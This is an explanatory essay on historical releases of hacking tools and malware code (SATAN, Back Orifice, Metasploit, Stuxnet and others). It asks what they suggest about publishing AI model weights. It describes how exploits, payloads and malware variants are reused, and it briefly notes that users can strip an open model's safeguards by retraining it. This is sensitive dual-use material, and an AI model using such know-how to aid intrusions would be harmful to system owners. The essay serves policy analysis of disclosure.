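# Public releases of hacking tools and malware code, and what they suggest about releasing AI model weights

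## What gets released, and how a release can help or harm

Security researchers have published software for breaking into computers since the mid-1990s. They write these offensive security tools so that owners can attack their own systems and find the weak points, but real attackers use them too. Other attack code becomes public without any such purpose. Criminals post the source code of their own malware (software that damages, spies on or hijacks a computer), thieves publish code that governments or companies meant to keep secret, and malware leaves copies of itself on the machines it infects. Security professionals have long disagreed about whether such releases help defenders or attackers more. AI developers now face a similar choice over whether to let anyone download a trained model. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, both the company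 and its critics borrowed terms from the older dispute about software flaws, as Shevlane and Dafoe showed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020).

### An intrusion in July 2024

*CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025) describes an attack on a large US government agency that shows what the parts of an intrusion do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the victim, which ran GeoServer, a program that publishes map data on the web, on machines exposed to the internet. On June 30, 2024, a flaw in GeoServer became public that let a stranger run commands on such a machine without logging in. The attackers found the flaw on one of the victim's machines with a scanning product that professional testers also use, and they got in on July 11.

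The attackers got in with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in software. An exploit works only on software that still has the flaw, so an updated copy of GeoServer would have stopped this one. On July 24 they used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer machine, which the agency had not yet updated.

An exploit gives an attacker little more than access. The code that runs next is called the payload. In this case the payloads included web shells, which are short scripts that sit on a web server and carry out the attacker's instructions. The attackers sent those instructions from a command-and-control server, a computer used to direct infected machines. That server also held other programs, many of them public. The attackers reached deeper into the agency by relaying their traffic through the agency's own web server.

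From there they mapped the internal network, guessed passwords and moved on to a database server, using several separate public programs. A post-exploitation framework combines these jobs in one tool for controlling machines and moving between them after the first break-in. One example is PowerShell Empire, which appeared in 2015 as a product for penetration testers (people an organisation asks to attack it). Its user can gain higher privileges on a machine, collect passwords, copy data out and move to the next machine, according to CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, a 2018 report by the cyber security authorities of five countries. The report lists Cobalt Strike and Metasploit as tools of the same type.

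The agency discovered the attackers on July 31, almost three weeks after they arrived. It could have discovered them on July 15, when its security software flagged the relaying program on the first GeoServer machine, but nobody noticed the alert. The public tools had saved the attackers a good deal of programming, although at least one was familiar enough for the security software to detect.

### Four ways attack code becomes public

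Some authors publish their tools on purpose. The best-known example is Metasploit, a free collection of exploits and payloads that first appeared in 2003. These authors can choose when to publish, warn the maker of the flawed software beforehand and write a manual, though the manual helps attackers as well as defenders.

Criminals sometimes publish their own source code. In 2016 Mirai's creator posted the code for the malware, which assembles cameras and routers into a botnet (a group of infected machines under one operator's control), on a hackers' forum. The motive is uncertain, but it was probably not to help defenders test their systems.

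Released code can also be stolen. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that it had apparently taken from the US National Security Agency. The owner of stolen code does not control when it is published, and unless the owner warns the software's maker, the maker may learn of the flaw only when everyone else does.

The remaining route doesn't require anyone to decide to publish. Malware in use leaves compiled copies on its victims' machines, and anyone who has a copy can try to take it apart. Security companies found Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, in 2010 and learned how it worked by taking it apart.

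### Source code, compiled files and builders

The form of released code strongly affects what people can do with it. Programmers write source code, text that people can read and change. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, usually discarding the names and comments that explained what each part was for.

Someone with the source code and ordinary programming skill can replace one function with another, point the program at a new command-and-control server and recompile it. CISA and its partners described how editing hinders detection of China Chopper, one of the web shells in the 2024 intrusion. The part on the victim's server is plain text that attackers can easily edit, so a defender who searches for one exact file will miss the edited versions.

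A compiled file is easy to run but hard to change. This matters more for malware than for testing tools, because a copy of someone else's malware normally reports to that person's server. To redirect it, or to reuse only the clever part, a person has to work out from the machine instructions what the programmer intended. This reverse engineering takes considerable expertise and labour, as *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (2022) noted when it tested whether a model could do some of the work. AI may be making it easier, though it is unclear by how much. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with people at reverse engineering, cites security surveys that found language models useful but unreliable outside narrow settings.

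A builder requires the least skill to use. It is a program that produces customised copies of a piece of malware without any programming. The user enters a server address, picks some options and receives a finished file. Sellers of Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, supplied customers with a builder before the Zeus source code leaked in 2011. Users can change only what the builder allows, so files from one builder are likely to resemble one another, which makes them somewhat easier to detect.

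Source code also makes it easier to create variants, which are malware made by changing an earlier program's code. CISA and its partners found that JBiFrost, a program for controlling other people's computers that came to notice in 2015, is a variant of Adwind, which descends from a 2012 program named Frutas. It is harder to establish how common such reuse is, because most malware source code never becomes public. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) covers the source code of 456 malware samples from 1975 to 2016, which took two years to collect. *MASCOT* (2025) covers 6,032 Windows specimens from the code-sharing site GitHub and includes family trees showing which programs reuse code from which. Both collections contain only programs whose source code could be found, which are the ones others could most easily copy, so the rate of reuse among them probably overstates the rate among all malware.

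### What a release adds

Attackers' use of a public tool does not show that its release caused harm, since they might have managed without it. The relevant measure is the release's marginal effect, meaning what it adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Estimating this effect requires working out what attackers could do before the release, what the release added, and how long the gain lasted before defenders adapted.

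Shevlane and Dafoe start from "counterfactual possession", the possibility that an attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by discovering it alone or by getting it from other attackers. Suppose nobody had published the relaying program used in the 2024 intrusion. A capable group would have written or bought another, losing perhaps a few days, but a beginner might have got no further than the first machine.

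Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people with enough skill to use it but too little to have produced it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what is released. A difficult scientific result extends it upwards, because even very able people could not have found the result themselves. Exploit code that requires no understanding extends it down to "script kiddies", who run other people's programs without knowing how they work, and a malware builder should do the same. One release can therefore greatly help petty criminals without helping a national intelligence service. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because most potential wrongdoers have far less talent and equipment.

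How long attackers benefit from a release depends on whether a remedy exists and how fast it spreads. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes a flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Remedies for locks can spread much more slowly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to the building, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Attack tools range between these two cases. An exploit becomes less useful as owners install the patch, but a post-exploitation framework relies on weak passwords and poorly separated networks as much as on any single flaw, so no one patch can end its usefulness.

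How much a release helps defenders also depends on what they already knew. If they knew about a weakness, a tool that demonstrates it gives them no new warning. If they did not, or if they knew and did nothing, the release can bring more people to work on a fix, and it lets owners check their own systems. Simulated attacks suggest how useful such checks can be. CISA runs them on organisations that ask, to assess how well they detect and respond to attacks, as CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* explains. In 2026 it reported on two such tests, run at the same time with nearly identical methods. At a water utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, and the security staff cut off the affected workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. At a government services organisation, the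 software also raised alerts, but the staff did not respond effectively, partly because they received so many. The testers eventually gained full control in both organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Two tests are a very small sample, but neither organisation could have learned how its staff would respond by reading about the methods.

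Defenders' gains also fade over time. Detection software that recognises a published tool catches attackers who use it unaltered. In February 2018, for example, an intruder at a British energy company was discovered because he had left PowerShell Empire on its default settings. But attackers who have a tool's source code can change the features that the software looks for. They may also learn what to avoid from published descriptions of detection methods.

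All of this depends on the baseline, and writers on AI do not agree on one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of a downloadable model against closed models and older technology such as web search. The analyst first names the threat and the attacker and describes the existing risk and defences, then looks for evidence that the model adds risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Applying this to the automated search for software flaws, they judged the added risk from the open models of early 2024 to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They listed Metasploit among the means that attackers already had, so a release that people once argued over is now part of the baseline.

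*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead uses a world without significant use of AI as its baseline, and estimates how much risk is added when every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compares AI with traditional attack methods. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the narrowest measure in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, counting only what future releases would add to the models already public. Even if people agree on what a model can do, it could look alarming by the first of these measures and negligible by NTIA's.

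Measured against a narrow baseline, each release may add very little to the one before, yet a long series of them may add a lot. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly object to researchers who say that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They would have each researcher ask what decision the whole field should take. That is sound advice for someone deciding whether to publish, but a measure of what a past release did should account for the likelihood that a rival would have published the same thing a month later. The sensible baseline for a historical case is what the same people could have obtained just before the release, including anything from earlier releases.

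### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch how customers use the model, refuse some of them or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, can do none of these things. Users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further on their own examples, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. The developer also cannot recall the weights. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even when a company publishes weights on an ordinary website, deleting the page does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA did point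 out that legal demands for removal may work somewhat better for the largest models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres than on users' own machines.

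## SATAN, Back Orifice and Metasploit, 1995–2009

On April 5, 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema put a free program named SATAN on the internet. Farmer was an American security specialist who had just lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the plan to release it, and Venema was a security programmer at the University of Eindhoven. SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) was a scanner, a program that examines other computers across a network for weaknesses. It checked which services a computer offered, compared the results with a list of known flaws, and reported each flaw it found along with a way to fix it, but it did not break in. Farmer's earlier program COPS looked for similar faults only on machines its user already had access to, while SATAN could scan anyone's machine over a network.

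Farmer told Grimes (2005), in *Network security*, that SATAN grew out of a 1993 paper in which he and Venema explained how people break into systems and urged owners to try the same methods on their own systems. Venema told the Dutch magazine Computable that the idea dated from early 1992.

### What people predicted for SATAN, and what followed

Mike Higgins ran the US Defense Department's computer security team and chaired the steering committee of an international group of incident responders. He compared releasing SATAN to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to people who could guarantee they would use it responsibly. The Oakland Tribune compared releasing it to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses, and O'Reilly later quoted that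 line in a press release for its SATAN handbook.

Farmer refused, though he told the Los Angeles Times that "a great number of systems will get hammered by this thing". He argued that administrators had not applied known remedies for dozens of holes, and that only a visible threat would make them act. He and Venema did give some warning. According to *Summary*, a 1995 posting to a mailing list for administrators of Sun computers, they scheduled a test version for selected experts on February 24 and another for selected major sites on March 15, when the public could also read the documentation. Restricting the program for longer might not have kept it from skilled intruders, since in early February Farmer had watched Kevin Mitnick, then the best-known fugitive hacker in the United States, steal an early copy.

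The predicted wave of break-ins does not show up in the figures. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of security incidents, received 2,340 in 1994, 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996, while the internet grew several times over. The data are weak because reporting was voluntary and one incident could involve a single machine or thousands. The counts could miss a lot of extra scanning and some extra break-ins, but probably not a disaster on the scale the gun comparisons implied.

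SATAN also added less than its critics feared. It checked only for flaws that were already public, as Brown (1995) pointed out in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, though the information was scattered and mostly dedicated administrators knew where to look. A free scanner named ISS had been available since 1993. SATAN also ran only on Unix, an operating system then rare outside universities and large companies, so most of the people who worried Higgins most couldn't start it. Venema told Computable that half the visitors to its website asked whether it ran on a PC or a Mac, which he took as the mark of a true layman.

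Within three weeks of SATAN's release, defenders had two programs, Courtney and Gabriel, that alerted administrators to its scans, according to Gallivan (1995) in *InternetWorld Diary*. The makers of a commercial scanner used the publicity to sell their own product. Farmer had predicted that administrators would race to fix their systems, but they did not. In late 1996, when SATAN's list of security holes and remedies had been free for a year and a half, he surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and judged that intruders could break into or disable more than 60 percent of them.

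### Back Orifice and the case for full disclosure

Farmer was putting pressure on administrators, while the Cult of the Dead Cow, a group of American hackers, wanted to put pressure on Microsoft. In August 1998 the group released Back Orifice, a program that let a remote user control a machine running Windows 95 or 98, including reading its files, recording its keystrokes, and starting and stopping programs. Someone had to install Back Orifice, often by tricking the owner into opening a file, because it exploited no flaw in the software. It then ran hidden, because those versions of Windows barely restricted what an installed program could do. The group said it wanted to expose this weakness. Microsoft played down the threat and advised users not to install software from strangers.

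Back Orifice 2000 followed in July 1999, with source code, a way to add features, and support for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses. The group now presented it as a remote administration tool and pointed out that Microsoft's own administration product could also monitor users without their knowledge. Antivirus companies treated both versions as malware and soon detected them. Whatever the group intended, many users installed the programs on other people's machines. But similar remote-control programs, notably NetBus, were available before Back Orifice, so it probably added only modestly to what attackers could do. Its effect on Microsoft is harder to judge, because the company was already moving home users to the better-protected design of Windows NT, which reached them with Windows XP in 2001.

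Both releases relied on the argument for full disclosure, which holds that people who find a weakness should publish all the details, including a way to demonstrate it. A working demonstration ends arguments about whether a flaw is serious. Supporters reasoned that attackers often know about a weakness already, so secrecy mainly keeps the victims ignorant. Many also complained that software makers left private reports unaddressed for months and fixed flaws only when customers could see the problem.

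Eugene Spafford, the Purdue University professor who had supervised Farmer's work on COPS, came to regret helping to spread the slogan "no security through obscurity". In an essay for CERIAS, Purdue's centre for security research, he argued that secrecy does give some security because it increases the work an opponent must do, and that a flaw nobody hostile knows about poses little danger until someone publishes it with an exploit. He also objected to owners who learn of a flaw and try to suppress it indefinitely. His disagreement with supporters of full disclosure was therefore largely about how often attackers already know of a flaw before it is published, and neither side had much evidence on that.

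### How Metasploit made exploits reusable

SATAN identified security holes, and Back Orifice let its user control a machine once somebody had installed it there. Metasploit, which the American researcher H. D. Moore began in 2003, covered the step in between by using security holes to break into machines.

Until then a public exploit was usually a single program containing both the method of entry and the machine instructions to run afterwards, which typically opened a command prompt for the attacker. Anyone who wanted a different result had to replace those instructions with others that fit the space the flaw allowed and avoided characters the target program would reject. This took a specialist and had to be done again for every new flaw. Many public exploits were also unreliable, and some contained deliberate errors to stop novices from using them.

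Metasploit keeps exploits and payloads as separate modules. The author of an exploit module records the flaw's constraints, such as the available space and forbidden characters. The framework uses these to determine which payloads will fit, and it can re-encode a payload to avoid the forbidden characters. The user picks an exploit, a payload and a target. Programmers who write 20 exploits and 20 payloads give users up to 400 combinations, though some pairs are incompatible. A new exploit works immediately with payloads that others wrote years earlier, and the person who runs it doesn't need to understand either part.

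Professional testers gained the same convenience. They could choose a payload that proved access without doing damage, and they no longer had to trust code from an anonymous website. The website for Moore's project described its purpose as providing useful information to penetration testers, writers of detection rules for security software and exploit researchers, and filling gaps in public knowledge of exploitation techniques. The commercial products Core Impact and Canvas already did much the same job for "wealthy users on all sides of the ethical spectrum", according to a survey of security tools quoted in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007). Metasploit made the capability free, so small security firms and poor criminals could use it too.

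*Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) reported that by then Metasploit's volunteers were typically converting newly public exploits into modules very quickly, sometimes within hours. It also repeated a rule that the security specialist Josh Corman had named "HD Moore's Law" in 2011, which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the same rate as Metasploit.

### Four years of attack traces

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, of the Eurecom institute in France, tried to find out who was using the tool. They had data from about 50 sets of honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks, in 30 countries. Each set watched three internet addresses. The project sorted the traffic into about 150,000 clusters of sources that behaved in nearly the same way and so were probably running the same tool.

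In a laboratory, the researchers ran the exploits in Metasploit version 2.7 with every available payload against an identical set of decoys, which gave about 4,000 sample traces. They compared these traces with the clusters by the network ports contacted, the number of machines targeted and the number of packets sent. About 19,000 clusters matched, too many for all of them to have come from Metasploit. One exploit matched 3,287 clusters, probably because many unrelated tools contact the same port in the same way.

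Ramirez-Silva and Dacier therefore kept only the clusters whose timing matched Metasploit releases. About 700 had their busiest day within five days of the relevant exploit's first appearance in Metasploit. Another 1,300 or so peaked around a later release of the framework, and 80 more first appeared within two days of a release. Activity in the group of 700 was concentrated between the day before publication and two days after it, and then collapsed. The researchers had expected script kiddies to produce a slower rise and fall as word spread. They concluded that a small number of organised people watched for new modules, tried them across the internet at once and moved on.

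The filters produced part of this pattern, since the researchers chose clusters that were busy near a release. By a rough calculation, if the clusters' busiest days had fallen at random over four years, about 140 of the 19,000 would have landed in any given 11-day window. The researchers found 700, with peaks bunched in the middle of the window, so most of that group probably reflects a real response to publication. The evidence for the later releases is weaker, because a cluster could match any of up to seven more dates, and several hundred of the 1,300 could have done so by chance.

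The activity around a release was also not necessarily a response to Metasploit. Some of it began a day or two before the official date, which suggests that attackers got the exploit from another source or had an early copy of the module. In one case, a burst of activity from nearly 230 sources came the day before a release and reached decoys only in France and Luxembourg.

The conclusion about script kiddies goes further than the data allow. The decoys only imitated real services and covered roughly 150 addresses, so they mostly recorded people who were scanning very widely. They would have missed a teenager who tried Metasploit on his school's server, or a careful intruder who used it inside one company. The researchers acknowledged that the number of attacks was also small. They had set out to show what fraction of all attacks Metasploit accounted for, but although they reported how many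 clusters matched and how many sources attacked each day, they gave no total number of attacks for comparison. Measurements from real intrusions came much later.

The finding that still holds is that some attackers used new exploits within a day or so of publication, faster than most organisations could install a patch. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier did not call for secrecy, but they wanted Metasploit's contributors to know that their work was helping "well organized entities" with bad intentions.

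### Conficker

The worm Conficker brought the same problem to millions of machines. A worm is malware that spreads between computers without anyone opening a file. Conficker used a flaw in a Windows service that let an attacker run code on a machine by sending it a single crafted request. Microsoft issued a patch on October 23, 2008, outside its normal monthly schedule, because attackers were already using the flaw. Metasploit had a module for the flaw within about a week, and Conficker appeared in late November.

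The module does seem to have helped whoever wrote the worm. Researchers at the security company McAfee reported in January 2009 that the worm's exploit used Metasploit code. The most useful part was probably the module's knowledge of different Windows versions. An exploit of this type has to send the program to a particular address in memory, which varies with the version and language of Windows. The wrong address crashes the service without infecting the computer. Without the module, somebody building a worm for worldwide use would have had to collect and test those addresses on many installations.

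This does not show that Metasploit caused the outbreak. Criminals had a working exploit before the patch existed, and other exploit code was public by the time the module appeared. The people who wrote the worm were also skilled. They signed their updates cryptographically so that nobody else could take over the infected machines, and by the end of December they were using MD6, a cryptographic function published only that autumn. People this skilled could have produced the addresses themselves, so the module probably saved them days or weeks of work. Later versions of Conficker also spread through weak passwords and USB drives, which required no exploit.

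The patch came out about four weeks before the worm, and many victims had still not installed it months later. They could have found out which of their machines were exposed by running Metasploit's module. The Metasploit project faced a similar choice in 2019 over a Windows flaw named BlueKeep.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, tried to replace the computer scientists' slogan "no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' slogan "loose lips sink ships" with a set of conditions for when disclosure helps security. In his 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, Swire asked how much a disclosure helps attackers by telling them something they would not have found, and how much it helps defenders by improving the defence or alerting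 more people. Combining the answers gives four cases.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Military: keep secret |

Attackers learn less from a disclosure when they could learn the same things by attacking. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of the theory, Swire (2001) named three factors: whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they can share what they learn. Where all three are high, a secret will not last, and its owner loses little by publishing it.

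His example of useful secrecy is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. A first-time trespasser falls in. If he dies there, his friends don't learn about the pit and may fall in too, but if he escapes and tells them where it is, it becomes useless. The owner can then fill it in and dig another elsewhere. Publishing a map of the pit would help trespassers a great deal and wouldn't help the owner.

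His example in favor of openness was "Openfirewall", an imaginary program sold to many companies to keep intruders out of their networks. Attackers anywhere can probe it thousands of times with almost no effort, see at once when a probe succeeds, and post the method online. Hiding its design therefore delays them only briefly. Public attacks also give the maker a reason to fix the program, and each fix protects every customer.

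The draft also gives an example of how repeated attempts help. Suppose a program has twelve ways in, and its designer has set traps on eleven of them that freeze the program permanently. Someone with a single copy has a one in twelve chance of getting in, while someone with twelve copies is certain to get in and will need six or seven attempts on average.

Swire kept this example in the 2004 article, and Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold the attack tool Canvas, criticized it. Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, called the article "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit. He did not explain the flaw in the example, but presumably it is that software can be copied, so an attacker with one copy can try more than once. This weakens the example but not Swire's rule, because it means that attackers can nearly always repeat an attack on software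 they possess. Aitel's better objection was that you know if somebody stole your chair today, but you may not know if somebody hacked your computer. In Swire's account, the gains from openness depend on defenders learning from attacks, which they can do only if they notice them.

In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security writer Adam Shostack (2004) doubted that anyone could supply the numbers, because an outsider can hardly tell how well information circulates among criminals. He argued that a defender who underestimates how fast attackers learn will keep a secret too long. He added that attackers need only enough information to succeed. Swire replied in a comment that, if so, attackers are already closer to knowing everything relevant, which weakens the case for secrecy.

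The model does explain why Higgins and Farmer disagreed. Swire held that secrecy suits organisations that, like an army, can identify their defenders and order them to act, and that publication works better when a defence has many users who can't be reached without also telling attackers and can't be compelled to install a fix. Higgins worked in a military-style organisation, while Farmer was trying to reach the owners of three million machines.

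Swire's model fits Metasploit less well, because its variables concern information and most of what a Metasploit module contains may already be public. The module saves its users work. That would count for little under his test for attackers, although it is what most helps people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

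## Why few attackers reused Stuxnet, 2010–2026

Unlike Metasploit, which was built to make exploits easy for strangers to reuse, Stuxnet was meant to stay secret. The worm was aimed at Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, but it became public because it spread far beyond the plant. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it on June 17, 2010, and by late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Former officials and security specialists warned that others would use it against power grids and waterworks. As of 2026 there is no public record of anyone reusing its sabotage code, although attackers have used one of its Windows exploits against millions of computers.

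### What became public

By February 2011 the American security company Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct compiled samples of Stuxnet, in three versions. It published its findings in the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a report of nearly 70 pages that first appeared in September 2010 and described the worm's parts in detail, including the makes of equipment it looked for.

In February 2011 members of Anonymous, a loose network of online activists, broke into the security firm HBGary and found a copy of Stuxnet in its email. They posted the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs approximate source code from machine instructions. The output at first covered only part of the worm, according to Softpedia (2011), and a contributor later added output from a decompiler that professional analysts use. The Register's *Anonymous hacktivists* (2011) reported that Snorre Fagerland of the antivirus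 company Norman pointed out that Anonymous had compiled files and a disassembly but not the original source. He added that the release held "nothing new from what is already public", according to IT Pro's *Anonymous empire strikes back against HBGary*.

No authentic copy of Stuxnet's original source code is publicly known, but the confusion continued after his correction. In March 2012 Sean McGurk, who had led cyber defence at the US Department of Homeland Security, said on television that "you can download the actual source code of Stuxnet now", according to CBS News' *Fmr. CIA head calls Stuxnet virus "good idea"*. He was probably thinking of the decompiled version. In 2025, flyingpenguin's blog post *Nailing Stuxnet, Zeus, and Storm* still claimed that the source code had become available and had led to variants.

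The missing source code matters least for Stuxnet's sabotage code, which ran on Siemens controllers. Programmers write code for these controllers in a language close to machine instructions, so analysts could read the sabotage code in Siemens's own editor, with little missing except names and comments. A lack of source code therefore does not explain why nobody reused this part.

### How the worm reached and altered the controllers

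Stuxnet targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run machinery. Engineers load programs onto them from Windows computers that often have no internet connection, so the worm had to reach those computers on its own. It spread on USB drives through a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. Within a local network, it spread through shared folders and two other Windows flaws, one in the printing service and one that Conficker had used in 2008. It also copied itself into the project files of Step 7, Siemens's program for setting up controllers, so that it ran when an engineer opened a project.

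Symantec counted four flaws that Stuxnet used before Microsoft had patched them. The security magazine Hakin9 had published details of one of them, a printing flaw, in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it. Stuxnet's developers may therefore have benefited from a public release.

To hide on Windows, Stuxnet installed its own drivers, programs that run with deep access to the system. Windows trusts a driver more readily when it carries the digital signature of a known company. Stuxnet's drivers carried genuine signatures from Realtek and later JMicron, two Taiwanese component makers, so the attackers had evidently stolen both companies' signing keys. Symantec noted that the two companies were close neighbours and speculated that a thief had physically entered both. In July 2010, Verisign revoked the certificates it had issued for those keys.

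On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the library through which Windows communicated with the controller, which let it add code to the controller and hide that code from engineers. It added code only if the controller was a certain model connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) made by a Finnish company, an Iranian company, or both. The added code waited until it had recorded about 13 days of operation at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes. About 27 days later it dropped the frequency to 2 hertz, brought it back up to 1,064 hertz, and then repeated the cycle. Meanwhile, the worm sent normal readings to the operators' screens.

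Symantec also found an unfinished routine for a larger controller. It expected six groups of 164 devices, which suggested cascades of centrifuges.

### Who predicted copies

Michael Gregg, of the security firm Superior Solutions, saw "the real potential that others will build on what is being released" after Anonymous posted Stuxnet's files, according to Oneindia (2011). The next year Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said more generally that a cyberweapon, unlike a bomb, survives its use, so others can study it and perhaps turn it to their own purposes (Nextgov, *CBS Takes on Stuxnet*, 2012). McGurk feared that terrorists or a hostile state would adapt Stuxnet to attack the power grid, water treatment works or nuclear plants. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who had done much to decipher Stuxnet, told CBS News that a copy would cost only "a couple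 of millions" and that the necessary people could be found on the internet.

Symantec was more cautious and wrote in its dossier that it expected few attackers to be able to produce anything similar. Orla Cox, a Symantec manager, said that reusing Stuxnet would take "a lot of work", according to Fox News' *Anonymous hackers release Stuxnet worm online*. Langner's estimate is compatible with hers, since a few million dollars would deter a hobbyist but be a small expense for a government.

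### Duqu and Flame came from linked authors

The people who made the spying programs Duqu and Flame did not need the public samples of Stuxnet, though the discovery of the two programs seemed at first to confirm the warnings. CrySyS, a laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, found Duqu in September 2011 and saw strong similarities to Stuxnet. In May 2012 CrySyS and other researchers exposed Flame, which was much larger.

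The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet cyberweapon looks to be one on a production line, researchers say* reports that Symantec and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky each concluded that Stuxnet and Duqu shared a software platform. They found at least seven launchers, the files that quietly install the rest of the malware, and these shared stretches of identical source code. Two belonged to Stuxnet, two to Duqu and three to no known program. Kaspersky dated projects on this platform back to 2007, three years before outsiders had a Stuxnet sample. It also found that the 2009 version of Stuxnet contained a module built on Flame's platform, so the Stuxnet and Flame teams had worked together in some way.

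Don Jackson of Dell SecureWorks disagreed about Duqu, arguing that other features of the attacks pointed to different authors. The shared code could mean that separate groups had used the same kit. But that kit would still have been private, so even on his account Duqu would not be a case of outsiders learning from a public release.

### The CrySyS experiment of 2013

Bencsáth, Buttyán and colleagues at the Budapest laboratory then tried to do what Hayden had warned about. In *Abusing Duqu, Flame, MiniFlame*, they imagined a government that had discovered these programs early and kept quiet, so that no antivirus product recognised them. They asked how much extra work it would take to turn the programs to new uses, treating every published analysis as already known.

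All four trials worked to some extent. Duqu broke into computers by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled fonts, and the team got it to install their own program. Flame could pose as Microsoft's update service, and it also delivered their program, but only within a local network. That limit was built into digitally signed files, so the team could not change it, and Bencsáth wondered whether Flame's developers had intended this. The team also built a command-and-control server for miniFlame, a small remote-control program related to Flame. Duqu's keystroke recorder needed hardly any adaptation.

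The direct work of adapting the malware took only 100 to 150 hours, but the preparation took much longer, even for people who had discovered Duqu and knew it unusually well. Published analyses left out details they needed and contained some mistakes. Adapting the Duqu exploit took perhaps almost as much effort as writing basic code of the same type, and taking over miniFlame probably took more than writing such a tool from scratch. The keystroke recorder was easy to reuse, but reusing it was pointless because many others were available online. Dark Reading's *A Flame, Duqu Test-Drive* (2013) quoted Bencsáth as saying that attackers could certainly reconfigure such malware, but that the benefit to them "would be hard to judge".

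These results suggest that the "Goldilocks zone" was narrow for most of the code, because almost anyone able to adapt it could have written a substitute. The Duqu font exploit was the main exception. Flaws that valuable are hard to find, and the makers of criminal exploit kits eventually adopted the exploit. Bencsáth ran out of time to test Stuxnet itself, which would have been harder to adapt, since every Windows computer has keystrokes to record but very few control a centrifuge.

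### The shortcut exploit spread widely

Herr and Armbrust's *Milware*, a small comparison of state and criminal malware, gives one reason why exploits move between attackers more easily than payloads do. An exploit works wherever the flawed software runs, while a payload is built for the specific effect its author wants. The two criminal programs in the sample each had their own payload but used the same commercial exploit kit.

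Stuxnet's shortcut exploit was particularly convenient because Windows ran the attacker's code as soon as someone opened a folder containing a booby-trapped shortcut. Between November 2013 and June 2014, more than three years after Microsoft's patch, Kaspersky's software detected exploits for this flaw more than 50 million times on more than 19 million computers, according to Kaspersky's *The echo of Stuxnet*. About 64 percent of the detections were on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting during that period, and 42 percent were in Vietnam.

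The numbers count what Kaspersky's software detected, so they do not mean that 19 million break-ins succeeded. Some of the malware also inflates them. The worm Sality, for example, generates malicious shortcuts and spreads them across a local network, so one infected machine can set off alerts on many others. Still, the exploit was the most widespread one in both 2015 and 2016, when it reached 27 and then about 25 percent of the users who encountered any exploit, according to Kaspersky's *Attacks with Exploits*. By that count, roughly a million people encountered it in 2016.

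It is harder to say how much of this was due to Stuxnet, because other attackers had the exploit first. Symantec's timeline records a variant of Zlob, a common criminal program, using the flaw in November 2008. Naikon, a Chinese-speaking hacking group, used it around 2009, according to Packet Storm's *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet Worlds Most Exploited*. Kaspersky dated the first malware to use it to July 2010. The earlier cases contradict that date, but wide use does seem to have begun only after Stuxnet's discovery. Metasploit added a module for the flaw before Microsoft issued the patch on August 2, so attackers no longer needed a copy of the worm to get the exploit.

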